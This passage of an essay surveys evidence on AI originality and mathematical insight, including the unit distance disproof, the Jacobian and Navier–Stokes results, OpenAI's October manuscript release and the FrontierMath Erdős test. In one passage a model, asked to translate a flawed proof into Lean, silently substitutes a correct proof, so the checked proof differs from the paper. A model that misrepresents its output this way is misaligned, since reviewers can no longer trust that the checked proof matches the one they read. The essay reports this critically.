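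Mistakes like these would let old ideas past the critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), reasoning models were slightly better than others at rating the novelty of research ideas, but all the models did badly. The best, GPT-5, scored 17.2 on a measure where 100 is perfect. The models rarely rated an idea as highly novel or not novel at all.

### What reasoning training changes

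Reasoning training seems to improve the quality of models' answers more than their originality, and some of it makes the answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

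Most of the reasoning version's loss of variety came from imitating other models rather than from RLVR. The reasoning version was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million solutions written by two other reasoning models, which removed 62% of the base model's variety. Training on preferred answers removed another 4%, and RLVR restored about 4%, leaving 38%. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

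This is compatible with the finding that distillation can increase coverage, because a model can learn to solve more problems while giving nearly the same answer every time. Some of the lost variety also came from wrong answers. In creative writing, a judging model preferred the reasoning version's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they were 63% less varied. The versions trained directly by reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety but won only about half the comparisons.

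RLVR sometimes reduces variety more than this. In an Olmo version trained for ordinary chat, it removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's on GSM8K, where one method of solution dominates. Karouzos and colleagues looked only at final answers, so their figures don't show whether the chains of thought became more alike. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the variety of reasoning in models that handle both images and text dropped sharply in the first 20 steps of GRPO. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues that such a drop is expected when training rewards only correctness.

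Thinking for longer helps models with some creative tasks but not others. *CreativeBench* (2026) tests two kinds of task: combining ideas from different fields, and finding alternative solutions under given constraints. Turning on a model's reasoning mode clearly improved results on the second kind but made almost no difference to the first. Larger models gave more correct solutions, but not more novel ones.

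Wadhwa and colleagues tested combination on its own, with 931 questions about how two things are connected. One question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is linked to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A model could answer that Vettel and Piquet's partner, Max Verstappen, both drove for Toro Rosso. A link scores higher when few other people share it, so having driven for the same team scores higher than having the same nationality. A second link adds to the score only to the extent that it differs from the first. If two links each have a quality of 4 and the distance between them is 0.1, the second adds at most 0.4.

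The strongest models scored highest, but no single model found all the good links. Reasoning models weren't always better than other models, and giving them more tokens to think with didn't reliably raise their scores. Wadhwa and colleagues also told models to be creative and asked them again for something different, but this brought only limited improvement.

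## How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

Creativity tests reward unusual answers whether or not they are useful, and the AI-generated research ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment lost much of their appeal once people carried them out. Mathematicians can check a proof, so an original proof is better evidence of insight. An internal OpenAI model produced an original disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, as the company announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and separate commentaries by nine mathematicians, who discuss what kind of thinking it took. OpenAI solicited the paper but had no direct part in writing it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough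 yet*.

### Erdős's grid

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs and a large square grid gives about 2n, so in both cases the number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of points.

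A grid with finer spacing can have more pairs of points one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* illustrates this with a spacing of 1/5. Each point is then one unit from the points five steps away along its row and column, and from those three steps away along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Away from the edges, every point has 12 neighbours at distance 1, compared with four when the spacing is 1. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

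Erdős's problem is then to find a number m that is a sum of two squares in many ways, and to space the grid at 1/√m. It helps to treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying gives a point at distance √65 from the origin:

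(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Every additional prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, and so doubles the number of neighbours:

| m | Prime factors | Neighbours one unit away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

But each doubling requires the grid to grow by a larger factor than the last. If the grid is too small, most of the new neighbours fall outside it, so the number of points has to grow roughly in step with m. The first doubling multiplies m by 5, the next by 13, then 17, then 29, and the factor keeps rising as the small primes run out. Erdős's grids therefore give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero, though very slowly.

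Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than the grid, so the exponent always falls towards 1 as n grows. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), was much higher and dated from 1984. But nobody had beaten the grid, and there was other evidence for the conjecture. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, cites a 2025 proof that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance.

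### Number systems of growing degree

For infinitely many values of n, OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. However small δ is, it eventually exceeds the addition to the exponent allowed by the conjecture, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) introduces the principle behind it with a simpler problem. The numbers 0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 14 have 26 distinct pairwise sums and 25 distinct differences. If we instead use every list of d numbers from this set, and add or subtract the lists entry by entry, there are 26^d sums and 25^d differences. With lists of 100 numbers, there are about 50 times as many sums as differences. A small advantage in one dimension becomes a higher exponent when the number of dimensions can grow without limit.

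To get a similar advantage for unit distances, the model replaced the Gaussian integers with an infinite sequence of number systems of higher and higher degree. The degree of a system is the number of whole numbers needed to specify one of its members, so the Gaussian integers have degree 2.

A higher degree helps because it lets a prime split into more factors. The prime 101 has one pair of factors in the Gaussian integers, 10 + i and 10 − i, but 32 pairs in a degree-64 system built from i and the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33. Choosing one factor from each pair gives over four billion combinations from a single prime. Erdős had to keep adding larger primes, whereas the new construction keeps the same primes and raises the degree.

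Suppose that at degree d the construction has about A^d points, each with about B^d neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Then

neighbours per point = n^δ, with δ = log B / log A

If A were a million and B were 2, δ would be about 0.05.

These systems have too many dimensions to fit on a flat surface, so the model projected them back to the plane. A smaller example shows how this works. Infinitely many numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are integers, lie between 0 and 1, including √2 − 1 (about 0.41) and 17 − 12√2 (about 0.03), so they don't form a grid on a line. Reversing the sign of √2 gives each number a partner, which is about −2.41 for the first and 34 for the second. If we plot each number against its partner, the points form a regular lattice in the plane, and the original numbers are the projection of that lattice onto one axis. If we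 keep only the numbers whose partners are also small, we get a finite set.

In the model's systems, each number has many partners, and each partner is a point in a plane of its own. Together these points form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. The final arrangement is the shadow of a bounded piece of that lattice on one of the planes. The systems have the special property that a number at distance 1 from the origin in one plane is at distance 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point moves the point exactly one unit in every plane, so it stays inside the piece unless it was near the edge. In the shadow, the old and new positions are one unit apart.

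The count could still fail for two reasons. First, in most of these systems, a factor of a prime needn't correspond to an actual number. The combinations of factors fall into classes, and only combinations in the same class yield the numbers that the construction needs. If there are a billion combinations and a thousand classes, some class contains at least a million combinations, so the argument works as long as the number of classes doesn't grow too fast. Second, the lattice could become too sparse as the degree rises. An existing theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides infinite sequences of systems in which the classes stay few enough and the lattice stays dense enough for the count to work.

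### What people changed

The model produced the mathematics of the proof in one go, and people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Colleagues outside OpenAI simplified the argument itself. The model had used many primes, each to the first power, and sequences of systems based on cubic equations. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, saw that a single prime was enough if its factors could appear to high powers, and Victor Wang suggested systems built from square roots, which are easier to handle. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

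The model's proof gave no value for δ. The shortened proof gives about 6 × 10^−38, because it uses enormous powers of the factors of 101. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014114. With that value, the guaranteed number of neighbours per point doubles each time the number of points is multiplied by about 2 × 10^21. He also suggested searching by computer for better settings. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), whose author isn't a specialist in the field, soon reported such a search.

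The true exponent lies between Sawin's 1.014 and the old upper limit of 1.333. For small numbers of points, the square grid still gives more unit distances. Understanding AI built an arrangement of 1,345 points in a similar way, and it has 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

### Bloom's four conditions

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. In April he had put this one on a list of the ten best, and he didn't expect a solution a month later. His surprise lessened when he learned that the model had found a counterexample, and lessened again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He explains in the companion paper that people missed it because one good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions:

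1. She spends significant time on the conjecture.
2. She seriously tries to disprove it, although Erdős often said that he believed it.
3. She thinks other number systems promising enough to explore at length.
4. She knows enough of the relevant number theory to recognise that existing theorems supply the systems she needs.

If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom credits the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of technical tools.

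Not all the conditions require insight. OpenAI met the first by giving the model the problem, as part of a collection of Erdős problems. The fourth requires knowledge, and models have plenty of it. The second requires choosing whether to try to prove the conjecture or disprove it, and the model seems to have made that choice itself. Scientific American reports that OpenAI asked whether Erdős was right, and the number theorist Arul Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its chain of thought looking for a counterexample.

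The third condition was harder than it sounds. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one richer number system and use more and more of its primes. He shows that this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks. A mathematician who worked through a few examples would see no improvement and no sign that a number system of higher degree would bring any. The bound improves only when the degree increases without limit.

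Jacob Tsimerman had come close. At a colleague's suggestion, he looked for a counterexample using many number systems whose degree stayed below a fixed limit. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail. Even with that idea, he would have had to work out how large the primes and the region should be, and how many primes should split. He suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can work on such difficult problems for longer without being overwhelmed.

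These two accounts bear on the dispute about search. A search is easy to direct if the searcher can tell when it is getting closer, but here the intermediate steps looked no better than the grid. The model must either have continued without signs of progress or have had some other indication that the direction was promising. Persistence alone would be inefficient, since the model could have spent just as long on any number of useless ideas.

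Shankar's commentary makes the result look most like insight. He describes two changes of perspective. The first is that the model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system, whereas Erdős had kept the number system fixed and brought in more primes. This reversal is familiar in some areas of number theory. The second is that the model let the degree of the number system grow, which is much less common in a problem about a space of fixed dimension. Swapping what is fixed and what varies is a clear case of restructuring, like counting colours on the cut chessboard.

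Restructuring left a trace in the model's chain of thought, which includes the idea that high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". According to Shankar, the model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until it reached a passage beginning "Suppose optimistically that", and then worked towards the proof quite methodically. If a person did this, we would probably call it an insight. But the outside experts saw only an edited version of the chain of thought, so they can't say how the full record would look.

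### Gowers's hints

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, heard of the result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, and was relieved.

Gowers's reason was that a proof would seem to need a major new idea. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had used unexpected tools to solve a related problem, about how few different distances n points can determine, but even those tools had failed on this one. A counterexample, though, might come from trying many things until one happened to work. Gowers didn't claim that the model had done this, only that he could imagine it.

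Later evidence suggests that the success wasn't a rare fluke, at least on this problem. OpenAI measured how often its models could solve it with different amounts of computation, and Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time when given the most computation. A single attempt may still involve a lot of trial and error. Daniel Litt, who helped check the proof, told Scientific American that the model was lucky to find a problem where experts had missed something, though he guessed that such problems would prove less rare than people thought.

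Gowers thinks people may still do some things much more efficiently than models, but probably nothing that models can't do in principle. Comparing the two requires a measure of how hard a proof is to find. He and his colleagues at Cambridge have discussed using the length of the hint an expert would need to reconstruct the proof.

The length alone won't do, because an expert without a hint of k bits could try all 2^k possible hints. Gowers therefore suggests something like

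difficulty = 2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs to find the proof once she has the hint. Suppose that she would need a million hours without help, 5,000 with a suitable 10-bit hint, and 100 with a 20-bit hint. If we count each possible hint as an hour, the totals are about 1,000,000, 6,000 and 1,049,000. The short hint gives the lowest total, and a long hint that gives almost everything away doesn't make the problem count as easy. Gowers acknowledges that the formula leaves out the time spent exploring the wrong hints, and thinks one could adjust for it.

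He then imagines the hints that would lead an expert to the new proof:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number systems of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

The first hint seems to carry one bit of information, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but it should count for more if it is surprising. An expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would learn about 4.3 bits from it. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. The second hint is so generic that it carries very little information, yet he thinks it would get an expert quite far. A grid would lead the expert to think of the Gaussian integers, and then of other systems of the same kind.

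Gowers got the third hint from Sawin, who thought it would help an expert make substantial progress but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers argues that the hint is fairly generic in context and concludes that the whole sequence of hints is short, even allowing for how surprising they are. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer sequence. If so, models may have an advantage on problems whose solutions need few hints, because they know so much and can spend effort on ideas that seem unlikely to work.

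This may underrate the third hint. Sawin himself says that an expert who tried the obvious generalisations would have found no reason to let the degree grow, so she would have had grounds to doubt what the hint suggests. Everyone who estimated the length had also read the answer, and Tsimerman warns in the companion paper that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a cheaper model that anyone could use, also disproved the conjecture when he gave it a small hint, according to Understanding AI. This is rough evidence for Gowers's view that the hints needn't be long. It also suggests that the newer model differed partly in being able to supply such a hint itself. If so, models can have more or less insight by Gowers's measure, as the business-as-usual view predicts.

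### How original the proof was

Nearly all the ingredients of the proof already existed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes, following a suggestion by two other mathematicians. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built sequences of number systems with more splitting than the proof needed. Others had used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything "fundamentally new".

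Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard objects that the model's paper didn't properly credit this earlier work. If a person had written it, she would take that to mean they had come up with the ideas independently, but a model has in some sense read everything. Victor Wang thinks the model's chain of thought probably shows it drawing on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. This makes it hard to separate what the model worked out from what it recalled, and the proof alone doesn't show which is which.

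Wood also believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do so. Her claim is plausible, but it concerns several specialists who would already have been told to look for a counterexample. By contrast, Noga Alon, who has worked on closely related problems, says the model did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

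Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts most of AI's mathematical successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. This result is both. In Boden's terms, the model combined familiar ideas from distant fields and changed how the problem looked, but it didn't transform geometry. Bloom asks whether the proof teaches us something new about the subject and answers with "a moderated yes". Number theory is evidently more relevant to such problems than anyone suspected, but the construction provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

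Shankar nevertheless concludes that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. An insight needs no new ingredient, since people who solve the cut chessboard already know about colours and counting. The result therefore refutes the claim that models produce no novel insights, unless an insight has to include a new technique or theory. The objection to FunSearch, that the model was only one part of a larger search system, does not apply to this result. OpenAI states that it used a general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics and no surrounding software to search through proof strategies.

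This case is weaker evidence about how often models have such ideas. Wood points out that one success doesn't show how many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of problems in the collection that the model failed to solve. The case also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made the decisive step possible or only more likely, because OpenAI has not reported how often the underlying base model would find the same construction.

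Gowers returned to the subject in August in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), after OpenAI had announced ten further results. He suggests that models still lack a good mathematician's "nose", the ability to sense which lines of attack are worth pursuing and drop the rest. When he discussed open problems with a later model, it often claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress. He thinks that a nose might emerge with further training, but that models have less need to develop one when they can search so widely.

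He would be confident that models had caught up if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about sets of points in which no three lie on a line. That proof used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians hurried to see what else they could prove with it. The unit distance result doesn't meet that standard, because the model built its proof from techniques that number theorists already knew.

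## What models have and have not done on open research problems

Soon after the unit distance disproof, OpenAI claimed further successes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (1 August 2026), which presents solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI, the unit distance work had already inspired further developments in both fields. OpenAI also claimed in the August announcement to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution. Willison (2026), a blog on software and AI, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without finding a solution.

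### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns when a polynomial map can be undone. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. In this example, it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first.

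A map that sends two points to the same place can't be undone. A counterexample must be such a map and also stretch every region equally. In one dimension, squaring sends both 3 and −3 to 9, but it isn't a counterexample because it stretches some regions more than others.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X and said that Claude Fable 5, one of the company's models, had discovered it. Fortune (2026) reports that the counterexample is a three-dimensional map that has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere and sends three different points to the same place. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, whose title quotes the post, explains that this refutes the conjecture in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case remains open.

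Readers can check the map by working out nine derivatives and putting three points into the formula. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map, so the human contribution seems to have been mainly the question.

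The checks establish that the map works, but not how Claude found it or how many attempts it took. A short formula could come from a clever idea about where to look or from a long search through formulas. Monash Lens quotes a 2017 comment that "some smart undergraduate" might simply write down a counterexample. So although the case is strong evidence that a model can solve a famous problem, we can infer little from it about the kind of thinking involved.

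### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

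OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, meaning that its speed becomes infinite. In the company's solution, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. The Clay Institute's official formulation accepts a breakdown under a smooth force as a solution, so the result settles the prize question. It doesn't settle whether a fluid with no outside force could break down in the same way.

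Human mathematicians had already developed much of the approach behind this result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. Most researchers were using computers to look for singularities, but Martínez-Zoroa developed methods in his 2021 dissertation that didn't need computers. He and Córdoba stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination had a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

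Their outside force was too rough to win the prize. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces may not be smooth. A simpler example is the sum of the waves sin(4x)/2, sin(16x)/4, sin(64x)/8 and so on. Each wave is half as high as the one before but twice as steep, so the sum has a definite value at every point yet is jagged everywhere. The remaining problem was to build a cascade of flows whose combined force stayed smooth.

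OpenAI solved it with a large system of agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. The company's staff steered the work at several points:

1. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
2. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved that in about 50 hours.
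3. They then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million.

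Agents produced some of the most useful ideas, but people largely decided where to spend the effort. The staff saw that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, which is the kind of judgement that Gowers called a "nose" and found lacking in models. However, the staff based that judgement on a result that a model had produced.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI started the project because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later connected the rumour with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had been working on related problems with several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI did. They had proved that solutions to the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, but for Navier–Stokes they had only an unverified proof of an easier version.

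Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI knew far more about the pair's approach than it admitted, and that this knowledge might have reached its agents rather than a person. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It says that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

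The agents could not have simply copied their proof of the unforced Euler case from people who had proved the forced one. That work could still have influenced them more generally through training, and outsiders would need to see the training data to check. The rumour may also have mattered. Gowers's measure counts the hints that an expert would need, and hearing that a problem has been solved is one, because it makes a long attempt look worthwhile.

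Even if the agents saw nothing of the pair's work, they could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, calls those two the heroes of the story. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Antieau says similarly that the AI followed in the footsteps of people who had worked on this approach for years. The objection is fair, but most human proofs also build on earlier work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed to find a smooth force, and according to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams seem to have found one.

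### What Lean checked

A proof in Lean consists of steps so small that a program can check each one. People still have to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they care about. If it is, an accepted proof leaves almost no doubt that the statement is true.

Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The flawed proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

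Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof as well. For example, the paper claims to control a function's first m derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs five because it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

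In this case, the argument people can read differs in places from the one Lean checked. This matters more for the question of insight than for the truth of the theorem, because people have to read a model's argument to judge whether the model approached the problem in a new way.

### The October release and its errors

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in fields including algebra, geometry, probability and logic. All came from work with the same unreleased model. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its agents. OpenAI has not disclosed which problems they failed to solve, and it has published the agents' internal reasoning for only ten of those they solved.

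The method was much simpler than for Navier–Stokes. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, a model that subscribers can use. So most of these results did not depend on thousands of agents or on staff passing ideas between them.

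If all 372 results hold, the success rate is about 9%. But the same announcement says they "resolve or make substantial progress" on open problems, so some are only partial solutions. Hindustan Times counts 127 problems with Lean code, which would mean that about 3% of the problems attempted have formally checked results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a higher figure for formally checked results, about 42% of the main results as of late November. If failures took as much computation as successes, each success took about 32 hours of reasoning, counting the failed attempts, rather than three.

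Within two days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error. It later corrected others whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the writing as AI slop, but Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at credited other mathematicians better than before. Infobae also quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard, who thinks the release began a new era and surpasses even the Navier–Stokes result.

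A few withdrawals among hundreds of papers are weak evidence against the models, because human mathematicians make mistakes too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that Axiom Math, an AI company, had translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, into Lean. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Anthropic, which took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, said in November that it could now do it in 30 hours. At that speed, the backlog of unchecked October results may soon be cleared, though experts would still have to compare each formal statement with the original problem.

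On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around, from three dimensions to any number. Another contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are among those who will verify and explain the disproof, which comes with a Lean version. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has given that 1,147-page proof only to a committee of physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until other people can read it, it can't count as evidence of what the model did.

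### Why failures matter

Suppose two companies each announce ten solved problems, but one tried 12 problems and the other 10,000. The announcements look the same, but the first company's model can probably solve the next problem of the same kind, while the second's almost certainly can't. A model making wild guesses could produce the second record if a checker discarded the bad ones.

In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes and not their failures. He also said they often leave out how much computation they used, how far people guided the models, and how much of each solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise his points and add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*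 uses the word "denominator" for the missing number of problems attempted, which a fixed set of problems can supply.

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from the organisers' and contributors' own research. Each problem has a short proof that its author had never published, so an answer is known to exist but a model can't have read it. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems themselves. Thirty expert referees then reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and judged the novelty, writing and citations as well as the mathematics.

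Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven basically right, and calls such models useful but deeply flawed assistants. Nature concluded that the models fell short of top mathematicians. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, since a model that solves seven of ten could have a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. The organisers published the results on 10 June, so the results don't cover the stronger models of the autumn.

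### FrontierMath Erdős

Mathematicians had already solved the problems in First Proof. The research organisation Epoch AI worked with Thomas Bloom on a test whose problems were all still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on his Erdős problems website. He looked for the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model must prove or disprove each of the test's 68 conjectures in Lean.

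Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. It could run code and search 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom had to correct Astra's score, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and the test had charged it at about half the real rate. They counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real price, which ruled out a third one that had cost $405. They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and report those separately:

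| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two work, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every total from 0 to 15 in exactly one way. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best known sets had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as we like if n is large enough.

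Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, which would be very unlikely if it had the same small chance on every problem. Evidently there were some problems it could solve whenever it tried. Others seem to be far too hard for it, because 172 further attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. That result gives 95% confidence that the average success rate of such attempts was below about 1.7%.

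On a first look, Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and so do its four proofs of problem 126. Three of the five conjectures it solved turned out to be true, so its successes include proofs as well as counterexamples.

At a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, each solution costs about $10,000. Including all the extra attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. A mathematics department might consider either figure cheap for an important open problem. But 63 of the 68 conjectures remain unsolved, and nobody could have predicted before the test which five would be solved.

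Both numbers could mislead. The score may understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that nobody has formalised yet. Epoch AI also warns that Erdős's problems aren't a sample of all mathematics. The 3% doesn't contradict the 9% from October, which came from a stronger model working on problems OpenAI chose by an undisclosed method.

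### Solving problems, inventing theories and choosing questions

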